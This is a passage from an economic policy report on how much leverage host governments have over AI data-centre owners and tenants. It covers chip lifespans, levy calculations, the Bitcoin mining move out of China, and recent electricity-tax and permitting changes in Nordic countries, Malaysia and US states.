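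### How long the chips last

AI chips wear out slowly. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts their physical life at seven to nine years. Google's cloud business switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight years. In both cases the chips still worked. Zeoli also cites an American research cluster whose operators replaced six of its 1,056 cards. They had run 448 of the cards for about two and a half years and the rest for five months, so the failure rate was below 1% a year.

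Owners usually replace chips sooner, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Where power is limited, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use more profitably. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the replacement cycle at three to six years. Zeoli writes that a chip earns far more in its early years than later, and that the large cloud companies' accounts do not reflect this.

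Those accounts spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs a company $10,000 a year if it expects the chip to last four years and $5,000 a year if it expects eight. The large cloud companies mostly assume about six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks this is too long and estimates that the biggest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal points out that a chip can still work without earning enough to justify its cost.

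In Epoch's model, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The relevant loss in bargaining with a host, however, is the yearly fall in what the chips would fetch elsewhere, which company accounts do not record. Lenders to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, take a cautious view of that value. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that they write the chips down evenly over six years and make no allowance for resale value at the end.

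### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

The best evidence on how quickly computing hardware can leave a country comes from Bitcoin mining. Miners use specialised computers to compete for new coins, which they earn by adding transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. China once had three-quarters of the world's mining, but Rauchs found that its share was already falling sharply before the government banned mining in June 2021.

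Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that worldwide mining capacity fell by 38% that month. The fall roughly matched China's remaining share, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at almost the same time. Capacity rebounded by 20% in July and August as some of the machines started up abroad. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), capacity was almost back to its pre-ban level by 21 December, less than six months after the low point, and set a record in February 2022.

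The United States gained the most. Its mining capacity rose from 26 exahashes (billion billion calculations) a second in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Not all of the increase came from China, because American mining had been growing faster than the worldwide total before the ban, and miners everywhere were buying new machines. The figures show how quickly the industry recovered, but give only a rough idea of how much hardware moved.

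Many Chinese miners never left, despite a complete ban. Reported capacity in China dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped in September, faster than anyone could have built new hidden sites. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had carried on in secret, disguising their location by routing their connections through other countries. By January 2022 China again had about a fifth of the world's capacity.

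A ban is also much harsher than a levy. It takes away all of an owner's lawful income, so almost any other location is better than staying and obeying. Kazakhstan, where many of the miners went, offers weak evidence about a milder approach. After electricity shortages in late 2021, the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. Mining capacity fell by about 9% between October and January, but power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown alone could explain the fall.

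### Why AI clusters are harder to move

AI chips are harder to move than Bitcoin machines. Each Bitcoin machine works on its own, so an owner can run ten in a shed or ten thousand in a warehouse. China's underground miners survived by using small, scattered sites, some with off-grid electricity. The chips in an AI cluster work together on the same task and exchange data constantly. They need fast connections, liquid cooling and a great deal of power in one place. The 200-megawatt campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes would hold about 1,170 racks and need its own substation. To move the equipment, its owner would first need a similar empty hall elsewhere.

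Cape Fear Advisors reports that companies rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have installed it. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business, though the lenders could presumably waive that rule if a move would save their money. Exporting advanced chips to a third country may also require an American licence.

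Freight is probably a minor expense for a rack worth several million dollars, but the income lost during a move would be large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a gigawatt site would earn nearly $2 billion a month. If dismantling, shipping and reinstalling the equipment took six months, the owner would forgo nearly $12 billion, or about two-fifths of what the equipment cost.

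The loss would be smaller for an owner that had sold its capacity in advance. Huang has said a working gigawatt earns about $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, finds that this matches the price of contracts of three to six months, while contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much. On those longer contracts, six months out of action would still cost between $5 billion and $10 billion, or a fifth to a third of the price of the equipment, before any penalties for failing to supply customers.

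A seller would have similar problems, because a buyer would pay less for racks it could not use for months. Linda Li of Re-Teck, which handles used hardware, argues that owners should plan for a second use before installing the equipment (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Owners that have not done so will probably recover less.

### How much a host could take

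Suppose that a data centre costs 100, divided as Bank of America suggests into 80 for computing equipment and 20 for everything else. Its yearly surplus is 35. Its exit value is 50 today, all of it from the equipment, and will be 35 in a year's time. These numbers are hypothetical. With interest at 10%, the levy formula gives:

T = 35 + 35 − 1.1 × 50 = 15

The host can take up to 15 of the 35 before the owner does better by leaving. The owner needs the other 20, of which 5 is a year's interest on the exit value and 15 makes up for the fall in that value. The host of the mine in the earlier example could take 19.5 out of 20.

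A surplus of 35 is realistic. On a $41 billion site, it would be about $14 billion a year, which a long-term contract might leave after running costs of roughly $0.9 billion in Epoch's model. The exit value is much less certain. If nobody would move or buy the equipment, the exit value would be zero and the host could take the whole 35.

The largest levy also depends on how fast the chips lose value. It would be 5 if the exit value fell from 50 to 25 during the year, but 23 if it fell only to 43. If Burry is right that chips lose their value sooner than the cloud companies assume, a host may have less leverage over a new data centre than those companies' accounts suggest.

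The next table tracks the same site until its chips are due for replacement. The later figures are also hypothetical, but they reflect Zeoli's point that chips earn the most when they are new.

| Year | Surplus | Exit value at start | Exit value at end | Largest levy | Levy as share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 15.0 | 43% |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 22 | 13.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 12 | 11.8 | 49% |
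| 4 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 9.8 | 54% |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 8.5 | 71% |

As the chips age, the host can take a larger share of the surplus, but the surplus itself shrinks. By the fifth year the old chips are hardly worth moving, so the owner would accept a very heavy levy on what they still earn. The bargain does obsolesce in this limited sense.

### Each refresh is a new investment

Copper ore does not deteriorate in the ground, and Chile's mines kept producing for decades after the government took them over. A data centre that kept the same chips for a decade would be far behind its competitors. In the example, the owner must spend another 80 on computing equipment at the end of the fifth year to keep the site earning. It has not yet bought those chips and can install them in any country with room for them and permission to import them.

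At that moment, only the building and the power connection tie the owner to the host. Replacing them elsewhere would cost 20, or 2.6 a year spread over fifteen years at 10% interest. If a similar site is available in another country, the owner will install new chips at the old one only if it expects the host to charge at most about 2.6 a year more than the other government would. That is far less than the 15 the host could take in the first year after the new chips arrive.

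The host's position at a refresh is stronger if the owner cannot move to another site in time. A new site may take years to build and connect, and the owner would lose income while it waited. The owner could avoid much of this loss by starting to build elsewhere while the old chips were still running. The host's position is weaker if the next generation of chips needs different cooling and wiring, because the old building then saves the owner less than 20.

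Some contracts already let the tenant decide at regular intervals whether to stay. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes Meta's agreement for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre. The agreement provides for five successive four-year leases. Meta can give up part or all of the campus at each renewal, but it must then cover any shortfall if the property sells for less than a guaranteed price.

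Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a company punishes a greedy government by not investing again, fits AI data centres better than Vernon's example of a mine does. A data centre's owner decides every few years whether to replace its chips. It can refuse without abandoning a valuable asset, since the old chips are nearly worthless by then.

The threat does not always work. A host that took the largest levy in every year of the table would collect about 59 in total and then probably lose the refresh. One that took an extra 2.6 a year would need more than twenty years to collect as much. A government that cared only about the levy, and was short of money or expected to lose the next election, might prefer to take the 59. It would need another reason to keep the site going, such as jobs, payments to the electricity company or the hope of more data centres.

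### Moving the work and leaving the machines

An AI developer can also respond to a host's demands without moving any hardware, by copying a model to a data centre in another country and sending the work there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this in passing as a way for companies with sites around the world to relieve a strained electricity grid, by shifting computation to regions where demand is lower.

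In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh explains that training consists of huge batches of calculation that can run far from any user. Answering users' requests, known as inference, often has to happen closer to them because delays matter. A developer may therefore find it easier to abandon a training site than one that answers requests from the host's own population, provided it has another cluster large enough for the training.

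This option reduces what a host can take even if the machines never move and the owner could shift only part of the work. If the owner in the example has idle capacity abroad that could take over work worth 10 of the 35, the site adds only 25 to the owner's income, and the largest levy in the first year falls from 15 to 5.

### When capacity is scarce

In 2026 few companies have idle capacity. If a company's other sites are all full, work sent abroad displaces other work, and the company loses nearly as much as if it had switched the machines off. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors reports, a developer that lost a gigawatt and could replace it only on short-term contracts might pay around $40 billion a year, roughly what the whole site cost to build. Part of that price is a premium for not having to commit for years, but a developer in a hurry would have to pay it anyway.

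Electricity is also in short supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that companies should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to start operating a year sooner. A data centre that already has its power supply is therefore worth much more to its owner than the building and cables cost.

The effect of scarcity on the host's leverage depends on which is harder to find, powered buildings or chips. If buildings are scarcer, an owner who removes equipment from the country has nowhere to install it, so the equipment's exit value falls and the host can demand more. If chips are scarcer, an owner with a spare hall elsewhere can use them there or sell them at a good price, and the host can demand less. Both are in short supply in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, holds only about two and a half days' worth of finished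 products.

The host's leverage could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand. New capacity would reduce what the site earns and give developers somewhere else to send their work. If the surplus in the first year of the example fell from 35 to 22 and nothing else changed, the largest levy would drop from 15 to 2. A glut would also lower the value of used chips, which would make leaving less attractive and restore some of the host's leverage.

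## Whose capital is tied up, the AI developer's or someone else's?

The levy formula treats a data centre's owner as a single party that pays for the site, collects its earnings and decides whether to stay. That description fit Anaconda, which owned the Chuquicamata copper mine, ran it and sold the copper. Chile could therefore put pressure on the company by threatening the mine. At an AI data centre, one company may pay for the site while another uses the chips. A government that threatens the site may then hurt a company that has no say in training or testing AI models.

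### Owners, tenants and hosts

The theory applies most directly when a cloud company owns and runs its own data centre, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon often do. Any levy then reduces that company's return. Google also develops AI, so a government that hosts a Google data centre can press its demands on the company that trains the models. If a cloud company rents the capacity to a separate developer, the government has leverage only over the cloud company.

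Even a large investment in one country may be a small part of such a company's business. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that Microsoft planned $15 billion of capital spending in the United Kingdom between 2025 and 2028. That is less than $4 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies expect to spend about $670 billion in 2026. Microsoft would not want to lose its British sites, but it could survive without them.

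AI developers also rent from specialist operators, which build data centres, fill them with chips and lease the capacity. One is Nscale, a London company that has had that name only since 2024. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) describes the documents Nscale filed in September 2026 to sell shares in New York. The company had customer contracts worth $103.4 billion, but its revenue in the first half of the year was only $140.6 million. Its largest agreements, with Anthropic, are worth up to $44.6 billion, and it had not secured any financing for the data centre they require.

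Nscale therefore has to persuade shareholders and lenders to pay for a site that Anthropic will use. If a host government later imposed a levy, Nscale's shareholders would lose first, and its lenders would lose too if the company could no longer repay them. Anthropic would owe rent but would have no capital tied up in the site.

A lease can move some of this risk back to the tenant, as Meta's guarantee at Hyperion does. A host government would need to know the lease terms, as well as the owner, to work out who would bear the cost of a levy.

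An AI developer that rents its data centre, and so has sunk no capital in it, may still have a lot to lose while capacity is scarce. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors reports, a developer that lost a gigawatt of capacity leased on a long contract would pay $20 billion to $30 billion more a year to replace it at short notice. A host government could use that as leverage, but only while the shortage lasted.

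Whether the owner or the tenant pays may not matter much to a government that only wants money, but it matters a great deal to one that wants safety terms. Nscale cannot change how Anthropic tests its models. It could threaten to cut off Anthropic's access if the host government insisted, but Anthropic accounts for more than two-fifths of the value of Nscale's contracts. Anthropic and Microsoft together account for about 85% (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*), so Nscale is in a poor position to give either of them orders.

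Operators may be more useful to governments as intermediaries. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that operators could keep records of how AI companies use computing capacity, check the companies' commitments and help enforce regulations. A government could require this by law, and its authority to do so would not depend on how much money the operator had sunk.

In a third arrangement, the host country's companies or its sovereign fund (a state-owned investment fund) pay for the campus and a foreign developer uses it, so the capital at risk belongs to the host. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is an example.

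### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often foreign companies operate a country's data centres. They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

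| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other countries' domestic operators | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

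American companies run a small share of the projects but about half by value, and more than half by value among projects reported to have AI uses. Their true share may be higher, because many projects have no identified operator. Excluding those, American companies run about three-quarters of projects by value, both overall and among those with reported AI uses.

These figures are rough and old. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the current building boom. They used investment as a proxy for compute because few projects disclose how many chips they have, but the same sum buys more capacity in some places than in others. They also searched for "sovereign compute projects", so they may have missed ordinary commercial data centres. The total also includes plans that companies may never carry out.

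The dataset does not show whose capital is at risk, because someone else may have paid for the site an operator runs. It is better evidence of the legal reach of the operator's home state. As Richardson and colleagues explain, international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad, and the United States and China have both passed laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A host country that attracts an American operator therefore also gives the US government a legal way to obtain data stored at the site.

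The same principle gives Britain some authority over Nscale's data centres in other countries, and Britain could use that authority without threatening any sunk capital.

### Stargate UK

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, a group of companies announced several AI projects there. One was Stargate UK, a plan by Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain. The companies named only one location, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, north-east England.

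The British government made the area an "AI Growth Zone", and its *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* put the potential private investment at up to £30 billion. The American firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion of that to a site at nearby Blyth. The other £20 billion had no investor yet, and the government hoped it would come "from future partners", a phrase quoted in TelecomTV's *US tech giants underpin UK’s digital infrastructure future*.

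OpenAI promised very little. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, it said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later, meaning it would consider renting them. It had also signed a memorandum with the government in July 2025, but described the commitments in it as non-binding.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI could stop without abandoning anything because, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported, nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park.

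People disagreed about OpenAI's reasons. The regulation in question was mainly copyright law. The government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted works, but retreated in March after musicians and other artists protested. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the copyright explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons. Bloomberg Law noted that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public.

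Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of information technology for the British government, suggested to Computer Weekly that OpenAI might also be pressing for clearer support and more certainty about policy. If so, it was behaving as Vernon expected investors to behave before they build. Britain could offer OpenAI better conditions, but it had no OpenAI data centre at Cobalt Park to use as leverage.

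*OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) summarises a July *Guardian* report that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement. A Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), adds that official records showed no meetings between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. Asked whether it had visited, OpenAI repeated its April statement. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside.

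Unnamed sources told the *Guardian* that the government had rushed the companies into the deal because it needed a major announcement for Trump's visit. If they are right, ministers had tied their reputation to Stargate UK before the companies invested any money, so the government had more to lose than OpenAI when the project stalled.

### Microsoft and Nscale at Loughton

Nscale's other project from September 2025 was much firmer. The company pledged £2 billion to build a data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, and Microsoft agreed to be the main tenant. The site would provide 50 megawatts of capacity at first, and Nscale announced that it would receive 23,040 Nvidia chips in early 2027.

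Nscale had expected a grid connection by the end of 2026, but grid officials told it to wait until the 2030s. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out. That left the project without a publicly announced customer, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Microsoft Is Abandoning Plans for a UK AI Data Centre* (2026). Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

Nscale would earn nothing from the site during the delay, and Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) warned in July that the company might also owe penalties to customers that had reserved capacity. Microsoft only had to find its computing capacity somewhere else. Loughton made up a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, a person familiar with the matter said in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026),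 and the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

Nscale has probably lost far less than £2 billion. The chips were not due until 2027, so it may be able to use them at another site. Stan reports that an earlier *Guardian* investigation found the supercomputer's planned site was still a scaffolding yard, with no evidence of construction, so even Nscale, the owner, had sunk much less than its announcement suggested.

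Microsoft left because of the grid, not a government demand, so Loughton does not directly test Vernon's theory. But it does show who bears the losses when a tenant can leave. If Britain had tried to influence Microsoft by threatening the Loughton project, Nscale would have suffered most. Britain has more leverage over Microsoft through the data centres that the company already owns and runs in the country.

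A data centre's owner does not always take a loss when a customer leaves. At Narvik in northern Norway, OpenAI negotiated for capacity on an Nscale campus but never reached a deal. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there, on top of an earlier commitment worth $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In West Virginia, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for an Nscale site in March but withdrew in the summer, and Anthropic took its place, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

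When compute is scarce, an owner with a good site can find another tenant, but the Loughton site had no electricity to offer one. Even when the owner finds a replacement, the government can lose the terms it negotiated with the first tenant. If Norway had persuaded OpenAI to accept safety terms in return for capacity at Narvik, those terms would not have bound Microsoft, which took the capacity instead. Conditions attached to the site would survive a change of tenant, but they would have to be acceptable to any tenant.

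### When the host pays for the data centre

Abu Dhabi chose a different arrangement for Stargate UAE. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose shareholders include the sovereign fund Mubadala, would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

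Under Richardson and colleagues' method, G42's campus would count as an American-operated site, although Emirati money is building it. A levy on G42's income would mostly move money from one Emirati entity to another. The tenant, OpenAI, could instead gain leverage over the host. Once G42 has built the campus, OpenAI could ask for a lower rent, and G42 could not move the building to another customer abroad.

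The levy formula also gives the largest rent cut an owner would accept. If G42 owned both the building and the chips, had no other possible tenant and faced the numbers in the earlier example, it would accept a cut of up to 15 from its yearly surplus of 35. With a larger cut, it would do better to remove the chips and sell them. If American export rules prevented the sale, it would accept a cut of up to 35.

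The host has much more leverage if only the building is locally owned and an American company owns the chips, which account for most of the cost. In the example, the landlord needs 2.6 a year to recover the cost of the building and power supply, so the tenant could gain at most that much by forcing down the rent. The host, as landlord and government together, could take up to 15 from the tenant before the tenant removed its chips.

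G42 would also have alternatives if OpenAI demanded too much. Judging by Narvik, another large company would want a working site while compute is scarce. If that company would pay only 5 less than OpenAI, OpenAI could not get a price cut of more than 5. G42 could also use some of the capacity itself, since it develops AI models. Both options depend partly on Washington, which licenses the export of advanced chips to the Gulf and can set conditions on who uses them.

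The Emirati bargaining position is strongest while other approved tenants are waiting for capacity, and weakest if there is a glut or if Washington will accept only one or two American companies as tenants. In either of the weaker cases, the host would have sunk its capital and have no alternative tenants. Yew and colleagues' warning about oil would then apply, since the country would own the asset but depend on foreigners to make it valuable.

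Ownership does give the host one advantage over a tax authority, because a landlord can write conditions into the lease, including security terms for the building and the people who enter it, and can refuse to renew if the tenant breaks them. OpenAI would have to agree to those conditions before moving in, when it could still rent from someone else.

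## Have governments changed the terms for data centres already built?

Since 2023 Sweden, Norway, Finland and Malaysia have raised electricity costs for working data centres, including sites that companies had built under cheaper terms. American states have mostly delayed new projects and left working sites alone. None of these governments has made demands about how companies train, test or release AI models.

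### Sweden and Norway

Sweden's parliament cut the electricity tax for data centres to win them from neighbouring countries, where a government commission had argued that energy was cheaper. In January 2017 the tax fell from 32.5 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour to 0.5 öre. According to *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* (Johansson, Kriström and Falck, 2023), this roughly halved what a data centre paid for power. Digitalisation World's *Swedish Parliament approves lowered tax rates for data centres* reported that the cut covered existing sites as well as new ones, and that the government intended it as a long-term incentive.

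Amazon opened data centres in Västerås in 2018, and Microsoft opened three Swedish sites in 2021. The tax cut may have helped attract them, but Facebook had already come to Luleå in 2013 without it.

The terms first changed in September 2018, when the Swedish Tax Agency announced that only a company in control of the computers could claim the tax relief. Firms that rent out space for customers' own servers, including several Swedish-owned ones, lost it. Critics complained that the relief now mainly helped large foreign companies.

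The government also had reason to question the value of the tax relief, which had cost just over 1.3 billion kronor by 2021. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) found that only 80 companies had used it, against a forecast of 235, and that most of the money had gone to a few large ones. The government had attached no conditions on energy efficiency or waste heat, and had never evaluated the results.

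In September 2022 the Social Democrats, who had introduced the relief, proposed to end it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up household electricity bills, and the government expected new green industries to need the power and to create more jobs with it. From 1 July 2023 no data centre, old or new, could claim relief on the electricity it used, according to the Swedish Tax Agency's guidance, *Energiskatter*. The ordinary rate in 2026 is 36 öre, 60 times the final reduced rate of 0.6 öre, though the ordinary rate is lower in some northern municipalities.

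In *Remissvar avseende promemorian Avskaffad avfallsförbränningsskatt och slopad energiskattenedsättning för datorhallar* (2022), its reply to the government's proposal, the industry association TechSverige objected that Sweden was overturning a basic tax rule after only five years and at a few months' notice, for an industry that had invested many billions of kronor. It pointed out that Finland and Norway offered similar tax relief. Norway withdrew its relief in 2023, and Finland in 2026.

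In April 2026, Swedish companies were still asking for the tax relief to be restored, according to TechSverige's *Bygg Sverige starkt för och med datacenter* (2026). The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres partly blames its withdrawal for slower growth in the Swedish market. Electricity prices also changed a lot in those years, so the tax may not explain all of the slowdown. Johansson and colleagues estimated that electricity use changes proportionally less than the tax does, so a higher rate should raise more revenue. However, they had little data, and the effect varied widely between companies.

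In 2023 Norway ended a tax break for all data centres, largely because Parliament wanted to stop subsidising cryptocurrency miners. The government had introduced the reduced electricity tax in 2016 to attract large data centres, including foreign ones, and extended it to smaller sites a year later. Companies invested 2.7 billion Norwegian kroner in data centres there in 2019 and 2020, according to TechSverige. Officials could not find a workable way to separate cryptocurrency miners from other data centres, and feared that different rates would break European rules on state aid. The tax had been 0.48 øre per kilowatt-hour and is now 7.13 øre, the ordinary rate for business.

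The Norwegian government has refused to go further. Three members of parliament asked it to study a special, higher rate for data centres, but Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg rejected the idea in a February 2026 letter, part of the Norwegian government's *Dokument 8:105 S (2025-2026)* (2026). He saw no good reason to single out one industry and argued that data-centre companies needed stable and predictable conditions. Most members of parliament's finance committee also thought a special rate could make conditions unpredictable.

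### Finland

Google bought a disused paper mill at Hamina, on Finland's south coast, in 2009 and converted it into a data centre. Finland later taxed large data centres' electricity at the low rate for manufacturers, 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour. In November 2024, Google received permission to buy about 1,400 hectares of state-owned land in Kajaani and Muhos for €27 million, enough for a major expansion, according to Good News from Finland.

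The following year the government proposed moving both existing and new data centres to the ordinary rate of 2.24 cents, about 45 times the rate then in force. Google paused its expansion, according to Kavanagh (2025), in *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*. The company wanted "regulatory stability" before making its final investment decision, according to the *Google* page on the Kajaani site in Baxtel, an industry directory.

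The Finnish Parliament's Finance Committee heard from Google's country director, among others, and approved the tax increase anyway. In *Betänkande FiUB 28/2025 rd* (2025), the committee expected the increase to raise €47 million a year at first and €74 million by 2029. It also explained that owners could not pass the whole tax on to customers, because international competition largely sets the price of a data centre's services, so their profits would fall by roughly the amount of the lost relief. Finland was therefore imposing a levy on the owners, much like the one in the formula.

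To soften the change, the government promised a new ten-year rebate costing up to €30 million a year. The Left Alliance supported the tax but opposed the rebate. It argued that cheap, clean power, a stable grid and a cool climate would keep attracting data centres without the rebate.

The tax rose on 1 July 2026, and on 1 September the government dropped the promised rebate. Finance Minister Riikka Purra now said that Finland's appeal did not depend on tax subsidies, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). At the time, companies were building dozens of data centres in Finland and planning about 100 more, and the public was worried about electricity prices.

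Eight days later Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe. The money will go to Hamina and three places further north, including Kajaani and Muhos, where Google had paused. Other companies had also kept investing while the tax change was pending. Hong (2026), in *Meet the data center capital of Europe*, reports that TikTok announced a second Finnish data centre in April, worth €1 billion, and that Microsoft signed a preliminary agreement in June to buy 190 hectares on the west coast.

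Google seems to have cared more about power than about tax. It announced the investment together with a 22-year contract to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear power plant, which supplies a tenth of Finland's electricity and could not have stayed open beyond 2030 without new investment. Google's pause may still have been a serious warning rather than a bluff, but it applied to sites that Google had not yet built, and the government did not back down.

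### Malaysia

Malaysia attracted data centres with cheap electricity, a reliable grid and tax breaks. Johor, the state next to Singapore, had almost no capacity in 2020 but about 80% of the national total in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies. Singapore's halt on new large data centres between 2019 and 2022 contributed to this growth.

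On 1 July 2025 Malaysia began setting electricity tariffs by the voltage of a customer's connection instead of by sector, such as industry or commerce. Analysts expected large data centres to fall into a new "ultra-high voltage" band at about 60 sen per kilowatt-hour, as Tang (2025) reported in *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*. The resulting increase of 10% to 14% would cost a 100-megawatt site an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to an industry adviser quoted in The Star's *Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing* (2025).

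The new tariff reformed the whole system rather than targeting only data centres. Malaysia's regulator, the Energy Commission, said in *ASEAN's Road to Net Zero 2050*, an issue of its magazine, that the average tariff would fall by up to 19% (Mohanlall, Selveraj and colleagues, 2025). Household bills fell or stayed much the same while the heaviest users paid more. According to EdgeProp, a Malaysian minister later told parliament that data centres had to bear the extra cost of strengthening the grid so that other customers would not.

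Mahadhir Aziz, president of the Data Centre Association of Malaysia, accepted that the tariff needed revising but complained that the new rates were unclear, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Industries want dialogue with govt over revised electricity rates* (2025). He also warned that investment could go to Vietnam or Thailand, and told Reuters that companies with land and buildings in Malaysia "can actually still reconsider their investments".

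Vernon's theory implies that this threat is empty. But it is plausible from an owner that has put up a building and could still install the computing equipment in another country. An owner with thousands of chips already running in Johor would find the threat much harder to carry out.

Companies do not appear to have left in large numbers. By September 2025 they had contracts for more than 7,000 megawatts of electricity beyond what their completed projects used. They may have signed many of those contracts before they knew the new rates, but AMRO still expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from about 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to 3 or 4 gigawatts by 2029. The government was confident enough to turn some investors away. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had restricted new data centres unrelated to AI because of the water and electricity they used (Amin,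 2026, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*).

### American states

Among American states, Texas changed course especially fast. In late 2025 Governor Greg Abbott appeared with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment in the state. In August 2026 he said that data-centre companies had "dug their own grave" (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026, *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*). Texas ordered an audit of every project waiting for a grid connection, and the grid operator stopped connecting new data centres until the audit was complete.

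Abbott went further in September by halting all new environmental permits for data centres, including those that generate their own power. One project at risk of delay is Kilby in West Texas, where the oil company Chevron plans a gas-fired power station for a Microsoft data centre. Chevron's final investment decision could slip into 2027, according to *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026). Workers had already begun moving earth, but the developers had not committed most of the money. Chevron said it still expected to produce power by 2028.

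In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had recruited Amazon for a $20 billion investment, ended fast-track permits and non-disclosure agreements for data centres. He also said the state would not review a permit application until the developer had made binding commitments to community standards. New York had gone further in July, when it paused state environmental permits for large data centres for at least a year while it studied their effects. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) calls this the first moratorium by an American state. Local opponents had already forced companies to cancel at least $85 billion of American projects over three years.

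Governors were responding to voters. Sonnenfeld and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. They also cite estimates that data centres had added about $9.3 billion to what customers in 13 states paid for generating capacity in one year. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count.

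A host government that depends on data centres has more reason to be careful about changing the terms for existing ones. Virginia attracted data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. In Loudoun County, which has an exceptional concentration of them, they now provide as much as 31% of local revenue. The county would find it as hard to fund its schools and roads from another tax base as the companies would to move their buildings, and it has set aside $119.7 million in case that income falls.

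### The cases compared

| Host | Earlier terms | Change | Did it reach working sites? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Electricity tax of 0.5 öre per kWh from 2017, later 0.6 öre | Ordinary rate from July 2023 (36 öre in 2026) | Yes | Asked for the relief back; new investment reportedly slowed |
| Norway | Reduced electricity tax from 2016 | Ordinary rate from 2023 (7.13 øre in 2026) | Yes | Objected, but kept planning new sites |
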